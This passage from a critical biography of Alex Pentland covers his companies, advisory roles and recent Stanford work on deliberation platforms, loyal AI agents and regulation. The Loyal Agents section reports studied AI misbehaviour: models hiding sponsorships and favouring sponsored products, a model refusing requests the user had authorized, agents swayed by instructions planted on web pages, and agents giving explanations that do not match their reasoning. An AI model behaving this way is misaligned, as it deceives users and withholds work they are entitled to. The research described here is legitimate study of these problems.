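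The two sides disagreed about how to run research, and MIT's preference for open-ended work was well known when India signed. Negroponte's charge about rural development is harder to believe, because the government kept the laboratory going. It approved a restructured program for nine years and let researchers choose their own partners, according to the Kanpur-Lucknow branch of Media Lab Asia. The organization later became Digital India Corporation, a state-owned nonprofit company.

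Pentland also co-founded and co-directed the Center for Future Health at Strong Hospital in Rochester, New York, according to Boston Global Forum.

### From the laboratory to companies

Since 2000, Pentland has directed the Media Lab Entrepreneurship Program, which helps students turn research into businesses. According to the MIT Media Lab, he has advised more than 80 doctoral students, about a quarter of whom founded companies.

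Pentland's MIT profile describes the best-known companies as "co-founded or incubated by Pentland's lab", but his involvement in them varied widely. He co-founded Humanyze, which sold the sociometric badges, and Cogito, which analyzes voices in call centers. He licensed technology to Viisage, a face recognition company founded by someone else. People who had studied or worked with him started Ginger.io, United Villages and Dimagi.

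Even "spin-off" is too strong a term for some companies on the profile's list. One is Akoya, a network that lets bank customers share their financial data. The investment company Fidelity launched it and in 2020 brought in 11 banks and a payments company as co-owners.

**Viisage.** Joanna Lau's company, Lau Technologies, acquired rights to MIT's face recognition method in 1994 and spun off Viisage in 1996, according to CommonWealth Beacon. The license came through Facia Reco Associates, a partnership Pentland had formed, and Viisage paid the partnership a royalty for each machine that used the technology. Viisage Technology's *Form 10-K* (2003), its annual report to US regulators, describes Pentland's software as the basis of its face recognition products, and Viisage's own later software as essential to making them commercially viable.

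The product descended from eigenfaces and reduced a face to 128 numbers, whereas Turk and Pentland had often used seven. Its most famous trial was at the 2001 Super Bowl, where it compared the faces of 75,000 arriving fans with a database of wanted criminals. The trial produced 19 initial matches and no arrests, and civil liberties groups objected to the surveillance. After the September 11 attacks that year, airports became interested and Viisage's share price rose from about $2 to more than $14.

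By the end of 2002, Viisage's face recognition customers included more than 110 casinos, and its system in Illinois held 11.2 million images. But about 85% of the company's revenue came from identity cards, mainly driver's licenses. The face recognition division lost $10.6 million that year on revenue of $4.9 million, and by March 2003 Viisage's shares had fallen to $4.25. In 2006 Viisage merged with Identix, a fingerprint company, to form L-1 Identity Solutions. The French group Safran bought L-1 in 2011.

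Pentland and four of his doctoral students, including Ben Waber, founded **Humanyze** in 2010 as Sociometric Solutions. The company later stopped selling the badge, and its software now relies mainly on data that employers already have, such as email and chat records and door-card logs. This is easier to sell because nobody has to wear anything. But the new data can't show the face-to-face patterns that made the original research distinctive, such as who interrupts whom in a meeting or how evenly people take turns.

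**Ginger.io.** Anmol Madan, another of Pentland's doctoral students, co-founded Ginger.io in 2011 to apply phone sensing to mental health. Its first app tracked changes in how much people moved around and contacted others, since someone who stops going out or calling friends may be getting depressed. The company's main product later became human coaching by text message and sessions with therapists. It merged with the meditation company Headspace in 2021.

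Hasson built the company **United Villages** on DakNet. It used village shops and kiosks as outlets for digital services, and in 2012 the Indian payments company Oxigen bought 51% of it. This purchase explains the line in Pentland's biographies about rural service outlets for "India's largest payment solutions provider". The line is accurate, except that it is uncertain whether Oxigen was the largest.

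Vikram Kumar, who had worked with Pentland on a game for children with diabetes, founded Dimagi with Jonathan Jackson in 2002. Its main product, CommCare, is a phone app for health workers who visit people at home. It guides them through the questions to ask, stores the answers and sends them to supervisors when there is a connection.

The phrase "the largest rural health care service delivery system in the world" in Pentland's MIT profile probably refers to Dimagi, but Dimagi supplies software and does not itself deliver health care. Its reach also depends on governments, which can stop using its software. Hundreds of thousands of childcare workers in India's public nutrition program used a version of CommCare until the government replaced it with another app in 2021.

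### Alibaba, Aadhaar and "most digital transactions"

The MIT profile also credits companies from Pentland's lab with "the news and advertising arm of Alibaba", the Chinese e-commerce group. This is probably AdChina, an online advertising company that Alan Yan founded in 2007. According to Asian Legal Business, AdChina had sales of $51 million in 2011 and filed for a $100 million share offering the next year, but withdrew it. Alibaba Group (2015) announced that it was buying a majority stake in the company.

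Alibaba's advertising arm was Alimama, which it had launched in 2007, not AdChina. It bought AdChina to work alongside Alimama. Shanghai Daily's *Alibaba buys major stake in AdChina to boost online ads* reported that AdChina would remain an independent unit.

The connection to Pentland is also unclear. Yan has an MBA from MIT, according to MMA's *Alan Yan*, so he may have taken one of Pentland's classes or gone through his program. But neither that biography nor Alibaba's announcement mentions Pentland or the Media Lab. At most, Pentland may have taught the founder of a company that Alibaba later bought.

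The claim about Aadhaar is better supported. Aadhaar is India's national identity system, which gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. The MIT profile credits Pentland's lab with a company whose "identity authentication technology" powers Aadhaar. The lab is connected to the system through Viisage and then L-1. L-1 Identity Solutions (2010) announced that L-1 was one of three suppliers chosen for the system's first stage. The other two were Accenture and a consortium of Mahindra Satyam and Morpho.

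Each time someone enrolled, L-1 had to search the database to make sure the same person wasn't already in it under another name. This differs from authentication, which checks that someone who gives a number is the person it belongs to. L-1's software did the search by comparing irises and fingerprints. The company had bought Iridian, a leading iris recognition company, in 2006. L-1's announcement did not mention face matching, which Pentland's group had worked on.

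Some doubt remains because Martin (2012), in *Statement of Brian Martin, Ph.D*, testified to a US Senate subcommittee for L-1's successor, MorphoTrust, and listed India's system among the users of the company's face, iris and fingerprint technology without separating the three. Still, Pentland's lab supplied technology to one predecessor of one of Aadhaar's three contractors, which doesn't show that his technology powers Aadhaar.

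The largest claim is in his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which credits companies and open-source systems from his lab with managing "authentication of most digital transactions in the world". Boston Global Forum's version is "most mobile communications". Neither biography names a product that could be used to check the claim.

One possible origin is Kerberos, a widely used login system. Thomas Hardjono, Pentland's colleague at Connection Science, had earlier run the MIT consortium that maintained it. But another MIT project, not Pentland's lab, created Kerberos in the 1980s.

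### Advisory roles

Pentland has advised companies, governments and international bodies, though his biographies give few dates and sometimes list different posts as current. The dates below come mainly from European Forum Alpbach.

| Organization | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Chair of advisory board, from 2014 | Former |
| Google | Advisory board | Former |
| Nissan | Advisory board | Former |
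| Telefónica | Advisory board | Former |
| OECD | Advisory board | Former |
| American Bar Association | Advisory board, from 2016 | Former |
| UN Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data | Board member, from 2017 | Former |
| UN Secretary-General's office | Advisory board | Current according to MIT, former according to Stanford |
| UN Foundation | Advisory board | Current according to MIT |
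| Consumers Union, now Consumer Reports | Advisory board | Current according to MIT, but under the old name |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority Lab | Adviser | Current |

He also co-led the World Economic Forum's work on big data, privacy and development from 2007 to 2015. During those years he proposed that people should control the data companies hold about them, and for at least some of that time he was advising AT&T, which holds a great deal of it. AT&T, Google and Telefónica all had an interest in how any such rights would work.

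Readers of his policy work should know about the advisory posts because they are a possible conflict of interest, though they are not evidence of corruption. A reformer who wants phone companies to change has good reason to talk to them, and nothing in the public biographies suggests that the companies shaped his views. But some of his proposals suited them. Open Algorithms, for example, protects a phone company's customers from leaks but lets the company keep their data.

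His best-documented work for the UN was in 2014, when Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed him and more than twenty others to an expert group on the "data revolution". Its report, *A World That Counts*, argued that governments needed much better data to pursue the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015. It also called for a global partnership on development data, whose board Pentland later joined. His MIT profile credits him with "helping to forge" the goals' transparency and accountability mechanisms. This is fair if it refers to his advice, but the member states negotiated the goals.

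### Honors

The National Academy of Engineering elected Pentland in 2014 for contributions to computer vision and to technologies for measuring social behavior (National Academy of Engineering, 2014). Election is among the highest honors in US engineering, and he was one of 67 new American members that year. The citation does not mention wearable computing, the field journalists most often call him a "father" or "grandfather" of.

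Pentland won the 2012 McKinsey Award, which Harvard Business Review gives for articles in the magazine. The magazine published his article on building great teams that year. His DARPA prize for the fortieth anniversary of the Internet was for winning the balloon contest as part of a team. MIT and European Forum Alpbach also list a Brandeis award for his work on privacy, but don't say when he received it or who gave it.

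The description of Pentland as one of the world's "seven most powerful data scientists" comes from a 2011 list in Forbes. MIT's profile attributes the judgment to Forbes, but the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly made the selection. It was his well-informed opinion and used no formal measure of power or scientific merit. The list also included Larry Page of Google and Todd Park, then chief technology officer of the US health department. MIT's profile gives Park's title as chief technology officer of the United States, a post he took in 2012.

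Boston Global Forum gave Pentland an AI Pioneers award in May 2026. In its profile of him, the Forum gave his h-index as 160, meaning that 160 of his publications have at least 160 citations each. That is very high in any field. It also reflects a long career leading a large group, because every co-author gets full credit for a paper's citations. The eigenfaces paper, for example, counts equally for Turk and Pentland.

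## Stanford, AI agents and public views on AI

In spring 2024 Pentland returned to Stanford, where he had lectured in the 1980s, as a Center Fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). Center Fellows are appointed to a research institute rather than an academic department. He leads research on digital society for HAI and for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a center within HAI. Another HAI listing describes him as a visiting scholar at the lab, a title that probably predates the fellowship.

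Pentland said in an interview about the move, Stanford HAI's *Digital Economy Lab Fellow Alex "Sandy" Pentland*, that he wanted to run experiments on fixing social media and internet security. He joined the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and others on the *Digitalist Papers*, a series of essays on governance modeled on the Federalist Papers of 1787–88.

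His Stanford profile lists two projects. Deliberation.io is an online platform for public discussion, and Loyal Agents is an attempt to make AI agents work for the people who use them. Both apply the argument of his book *Shared Wisdom* (MIT Press, 2025).

### *Shared Wisdom*

Pentland argues, as he did in *Social Physics*, that people learn most of what they do from those around them, and that a community therefore decides well when its members can see what others have tried and argue about it. He now adds a history of AI as a series of systems whose designers ignored this. *AI's missing ingredient*, an excerpt from the book, describes four waves of these systems, about a generation apart.

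| Period | Technology | What went wrong, according to Pentland |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Mathematical methods for allocating resources | The Soviet Union managed its economy with them, using bad data and models that left out too much |
| 1980s | Expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists | Automated lending replaced loan officers who knew their neighborhoods, and local banks closed |
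| 2000s | Collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked | People ended up in echo chambers dominated by a few loud voices |
| Today | Generative AI | It recombines stories that people put online, along with their biases, and can change what people believe |

The Soviet example is the weakest. Leonid Kantorovich devised the method in 1939, before anyone used the term "artificial intelligence". Soviet planners applied it to particular problems but never ran the whole economy on it. Factory managers also lied to planners about their output, which would have ruined the plans whatever method the planners used.

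The banking example is better. Pentland notes that more than half of American community financial institutions disappeared in the decades after 1980, but automation was only one cause. During those years the US also let banks expand across state lines, so large banks could buy small ones. He also notes that companies less than a year old fell from 12.5% of all companies in 1980 to 8% in 2014, a decline with many possible explanations.

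Pentland wants AI to help people remember, compare and discuss, rather than decide for them. One example is his "AI buddy", an assistant that draws on all of a company's manuals and reports and can tell an employee that another department does the same job differently. In a December 2025 SuperDataScience podcast interview, *Why AI Keeps Failing Society, with Stanford Professor Alex “Sandy” Pentland*, he said that anyone whose AI tells them what to do has "made a mistake". He thought it would take at least several years for AI to become reliable enough to make decisions.

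The Boston Global Forum's *Shared Wisdom for the AI Age* (2025) calls the book "timely and profound", but Pentland sits on the Forum's board. Nicholas Carr's objection to *Social Physics* also applies to this book. Better discussion helps when people misunderstand each other or don't know what their neighbors think, but it helps less when they understand each other and want different things, as when a town argues over who should pay for a new school.

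### Deliberation.io

*DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a free, open-source platform that Pentland's group built with the political scientist Lily Tsai and others at MIT. Project Liberty funded it.

Suppose a city wants to know how its schools should use AI. A resident opens a link, reads some background, marks a position on a scale and writes down the reasons for it. An AI then asks about those reasons in what the designers call a Socratic dialogue. The resident also sees a chart of how everyone else answered, reads other people's comments and votes on them. The organizer chooses which of these steps to include and in what order. Participants have no followers, so they can't build an audience.

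The chart is included because people often misjudge their political opponents. Stanford University lists a 2023 study in which Alia Braley, Pentland and three others found that Americans are more willing to break democratic norms when they believe the other party would do so. In two experiments with a total of about 4,400 people, the researchers showed participants that their opponents were more committed to democracy than they had thought. Participants then became less willing to vote for candidates who break democratic norms.

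Pei and colleagues tested three features of the platform. In a large online experiment, people who received the Socratic questions wrote more thoughtful arguments and considered minority views more than people in control conditions such as grammar correction. Another experiment was about whether the military should act against peaceful protesters. People who saw the chart of opinions agreed more, across party lines, that peaceful protest deserves protection, and were more willing to sign a petition or contact a representative.

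But more agreement doesn't always mean better judgment. Some people follow a majority simply because it is one, so the same chart could do harm when the majority is wrong.

The third test was a pilot study of the order in which people read comments. Participants who first saw comments close to their own views, and then increasingly different ones, considered the process more legitimate and felt better represented than people who read comments in random order. This ordering may keep people in a discussion they would otherwise leave. An organizer can also use it to make a process feel fairer without giving anyone more influence over the result.

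Washington, D.C. was the first US city to adopt the platform and used it at a public session on AI on July 15, 2025. The city mainly concluded that residents want AI to make it easier to deal with the government, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*. City officials say the platform helped them understand residents' views and may extend it to other topics, according to StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking*. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has also worked with partners in Ghana. There is less evidence on whether any of these discussions changed a policy.

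Pentland's claims in interviews go well beyond the experiments' findings. He told SuperDataScience that the chart "just destroys polarization" and that people liked AI summaries of a discussion twice as much as human ones. In CXOTalk's *AI and Collective Intelligence for Smarter Decision-Making*, he said participants reported that the tool makes meetings "more than twice as efficient and effective". The claim about summaries is different from the claim about meetings, since people can like a summary of a meeting that reached a bad decision.

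### Loyal Agents

According to Pentland, Washington's residents wanted a personal AI to fill out their forms, explain regulations and find opportunities they might miss. Loyal Agents, which the Digital Economy Lab runs with the US product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports, has a similar aim. It began with a workshop at Stanford Law School in April 2025. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa were among the companies at a second workshop, according to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*.

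An AI agent is software that takes a goal, such as "book me a flight home", and works out and performs the steps itself. A loyal agent is one built, and legally bound, to act in its user's interest. The model is the US law of agency, which covers people who act for others, such as brokers and lawyers. It imposes four main duties:

- Loyalty: put the client's interests first and take no secret commissions.
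- Care: be as competent and diligent as others in the same role.
- Disclosure: tell the client what the client would want to know.
- Obedience: stay within the client's instructions, as long as they are lawful.

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a washing machine for up to $700. Without lying, an agent paid by a manufacturer could recommend that company's $690 machine and leave out an equally good one for $550. A loyal agent would recommend the cheaper machine, disclose any payment from a seller, and ask for confirmation before buying.

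In *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for the project, Greenwood (2026) proposes creating these duties by contract. The company providing the agent would promise to disclose any seller's payment that influences a recommendation. The user would set spending limits, approved sellers and other preferences in a separate file. If the company broke its promise, the user could sue for breach of contract, provided the contract was valid under local law.

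The contract is necessary because AI companies don't accept such duties now. In April 2026 Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found no such commitment. Even Consumer Reports, in its own user agreement, denies having a fiduciary relationship with its users, which would legally require it to put their interests first. Makers of legal software often accept limited duties, because lawyers can't otherwise trust them with confidential material. Greenwood takes this as evidence that other companies could sell loyalty as a premium feature.

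Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes software and standards that the project is also working on. A public rating service would test how well agents perform and how loyal they are. The Human Context Protocol would connect AI models to separate programs that manage the user's stored information. A third proposal would let a user give an agent limited authority to act and later withdraw it.

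Greenwood also tested GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, that month on 47 invented scenarios, with instructions to follow the contract. A second AI model judged whether each response met the duties. GPT-4o mini passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. In the failures Greenwood highlights, the model was too cautious and refused requests that the user had authorized.

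The model also passed every test of whether a seller's payment influenced it, but only three of the 47 scenarios included such a payment. That is very little evidence about conflicts of interest, which are the main reason for the project. Greenwood himself warns against treating the pass rates as broad evidence.

Addison Wu and colleagues found more evidence of disloyalty when they tested 23 AI models. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a 2026 paper by Cheong, Hua, Pentland and four others, cites this result to support the claim in its title. The paper is more pessimistic than the project's publicity.

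Cheong and colleagues argue that agency law assumes one client and one agent, whereas the companies that train the model, host it and build the AI agent all influence what the agent does. An AI agent can't reliably tell its user's instructions from text that a stranger has planted on a web page. It may give an explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Unlike a human broker, it has no money or reputation to lose, so penalties may not deter it. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the same problem.

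A contract answers part of this objection, because the company that signs it can pay damages, but a contract can't make an unreliable agent reliable. Cheong and colleagues also want companies to tell users plainly that current AI agents owe them no duty of loyalty. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report from the Open Markets Institute, an antitrust advocacy group, instead urges lawmakers to apply traditional fiduciary duties to AI agents that do the work of human agents.

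### What AI agents cost

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which Pentland co-authored, examines whether AI agents can estimate how much their work will cost. The researchers measured the agents' use of tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models read and write. Companies charge by the token. The researchers ran each of eight models four times on each of the 500 software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

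The agents used more than a thousand times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. Most were tokens the model read, because the agent resends the entire history of the task at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the history is only 50,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model has read 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000 = 1,275,000 tokens. Companies charge less for repeated text, but reading still accounted for most of the cost.

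The most expensive of the four runs on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. In the expensive runs, the agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5.

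When the researchers asked models to predict their own use before starting, the predictions were too low and correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most. Human experts' difficulty ratings were also a weak guide. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the rankings are out of date. Prediction may be improving too. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study by another group, describes a cheap preliminary test that can predict a new task's cost, and reports that more careful instructions can greatly reduce spending on some tasks.

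### Regulation and liability

In November 2025, Pentland argued in Stanford HAI's *Sandy Pentland* (2025) that lawmakers should rely on liability rather than detailed rules about how people may use AI. Companies would keep public audit trails of what their AI did and pay for the harm it caused. He called California's new law, which requires large AI companies to publish their safety procedures, the "zeroeth step".

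Pentland uses electricity as his model. He says that there are few laws about electricity itself, and that builders use safe wiring because otherwise people will sue them. This omits the electrical codes that American states and cities write into law, and the inspectors who check the wiring before anyone moves in. A month later, he gave SuperDataScience a better example, the UL mark on American electrical products. The mark shows that UL, an independent testing company, has checked the design against a safety standard. Pentland said that companies that meet the standard face fewer lawsuits.

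European officials rejected Pentland's approach at a meeting of the Club de Madrid, an organization of former heads of government. He recalled that they called him "too Anglo-Saxon". He replied that AI needs rules that work across borders because companies will run their models wherever energy is cheapest. Countries already largely agree on what counts as a broken sale, so he would treat AI like trade and require similar records. He conceded that this might not suit Europe.

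The harder problem is that lawsuits come after the harm. Compensation works for a bad purchase but much less well for damage that nobody can trace or that exceeds the company's worth. To make damage traceable, Pentland proposes audit trails, with cryptography to stop companies from faking them. The paper he co-wrote with Cheong and colleagues goes further and recommends duties that apply in advance, citing the EU's AI Act as one example, as well as easier lawsuits afterward. On this point the paper is closer to the European officials than Pentland is in his interviews.

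### Data, competition and social media

Pentland still holds the view behind the New Deal on Data. In 2024 he told Stanford HAI that anyone who wants to control AI has to control its data, through privacy and ownership rights. By December 2025 he was also calling for data cooperatives, modeled on the banks that American farmers set up in the 1800s when eastern banks charged them exorbitant rates. Members would pool what they know about prices and scams, and their AI agents could question sellers without revealing who the members were. Pentland told SuperDataScience that China's leader, Xi Jinping, "apparently did get it from me" when Xi described data as a means of production alongside labor and capital, but he offered no evidence for this.

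He has also written about competition between the makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. In a 2024 paper, he and the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel described this competition as strong but argued that the law should prevent a few companies from stifling it. In the CXOTalk interview, recorded after *Shared Wisdom* came out, he said that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls tenfold each year, so models would become a commodity and access to data would decide which companies win. If he is right, having many model makers won't prevent concentration when only a few companies control the data.

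In an undated remark to Forbes, reproduced in MIT Sloan's *Sandy Pentland*, Pentland blamed companies that maximize engagement to sell more advertising for much of the anger on social media. His 2024 paper with Tsai, *Toward building deliberative digital media*, proposes design changes. He told Stanford HAI that year that large experiments had found less outrage online when people had to pause before replying or consider how a comment would affect their reputation.

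He also proposed regulating accounts with a million followers as businesses, and said newspapers can't publish things just to cause outrage. But American newspapers can do this, as long as they avoid defamation and a few other offenses, so his proposal would put stricter limits on popular accounts than on the press.

### AI risk

In 2024 Pentland told Stanford HAI that he was worried about ordinary AI spreading through medicine, schools and transport, not about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In November 2025 he said that most people in Silicon Valley were either "doomers" or expected everyone to become "lotus eaters", living in idle comfort, and that both groups were wrong. He expected people to use AI in many ways, some of them bad, and wanted society to find the bad ones quickly.

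Pentland told CXOTalk that AI is "in some ways, never gonna be as smart as people", because it learns from the past and lacks context. But people learn only from the past too, and AI agents can now look up current information and run experiments. He gives the example of finance, where he says people working with AI do better than either alone, but this is evidence about present systems and doesn't support "never".

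Pentland has said little in public about whether humans could lose control of AI. He told SuperDataScience that agents sometimes break the law and that networks of them can "get lost" and stop doing what their users want, but he was talking about reliability. Neither that remark nor his dismissal of "doomers" shows what he thinks about loss of control.
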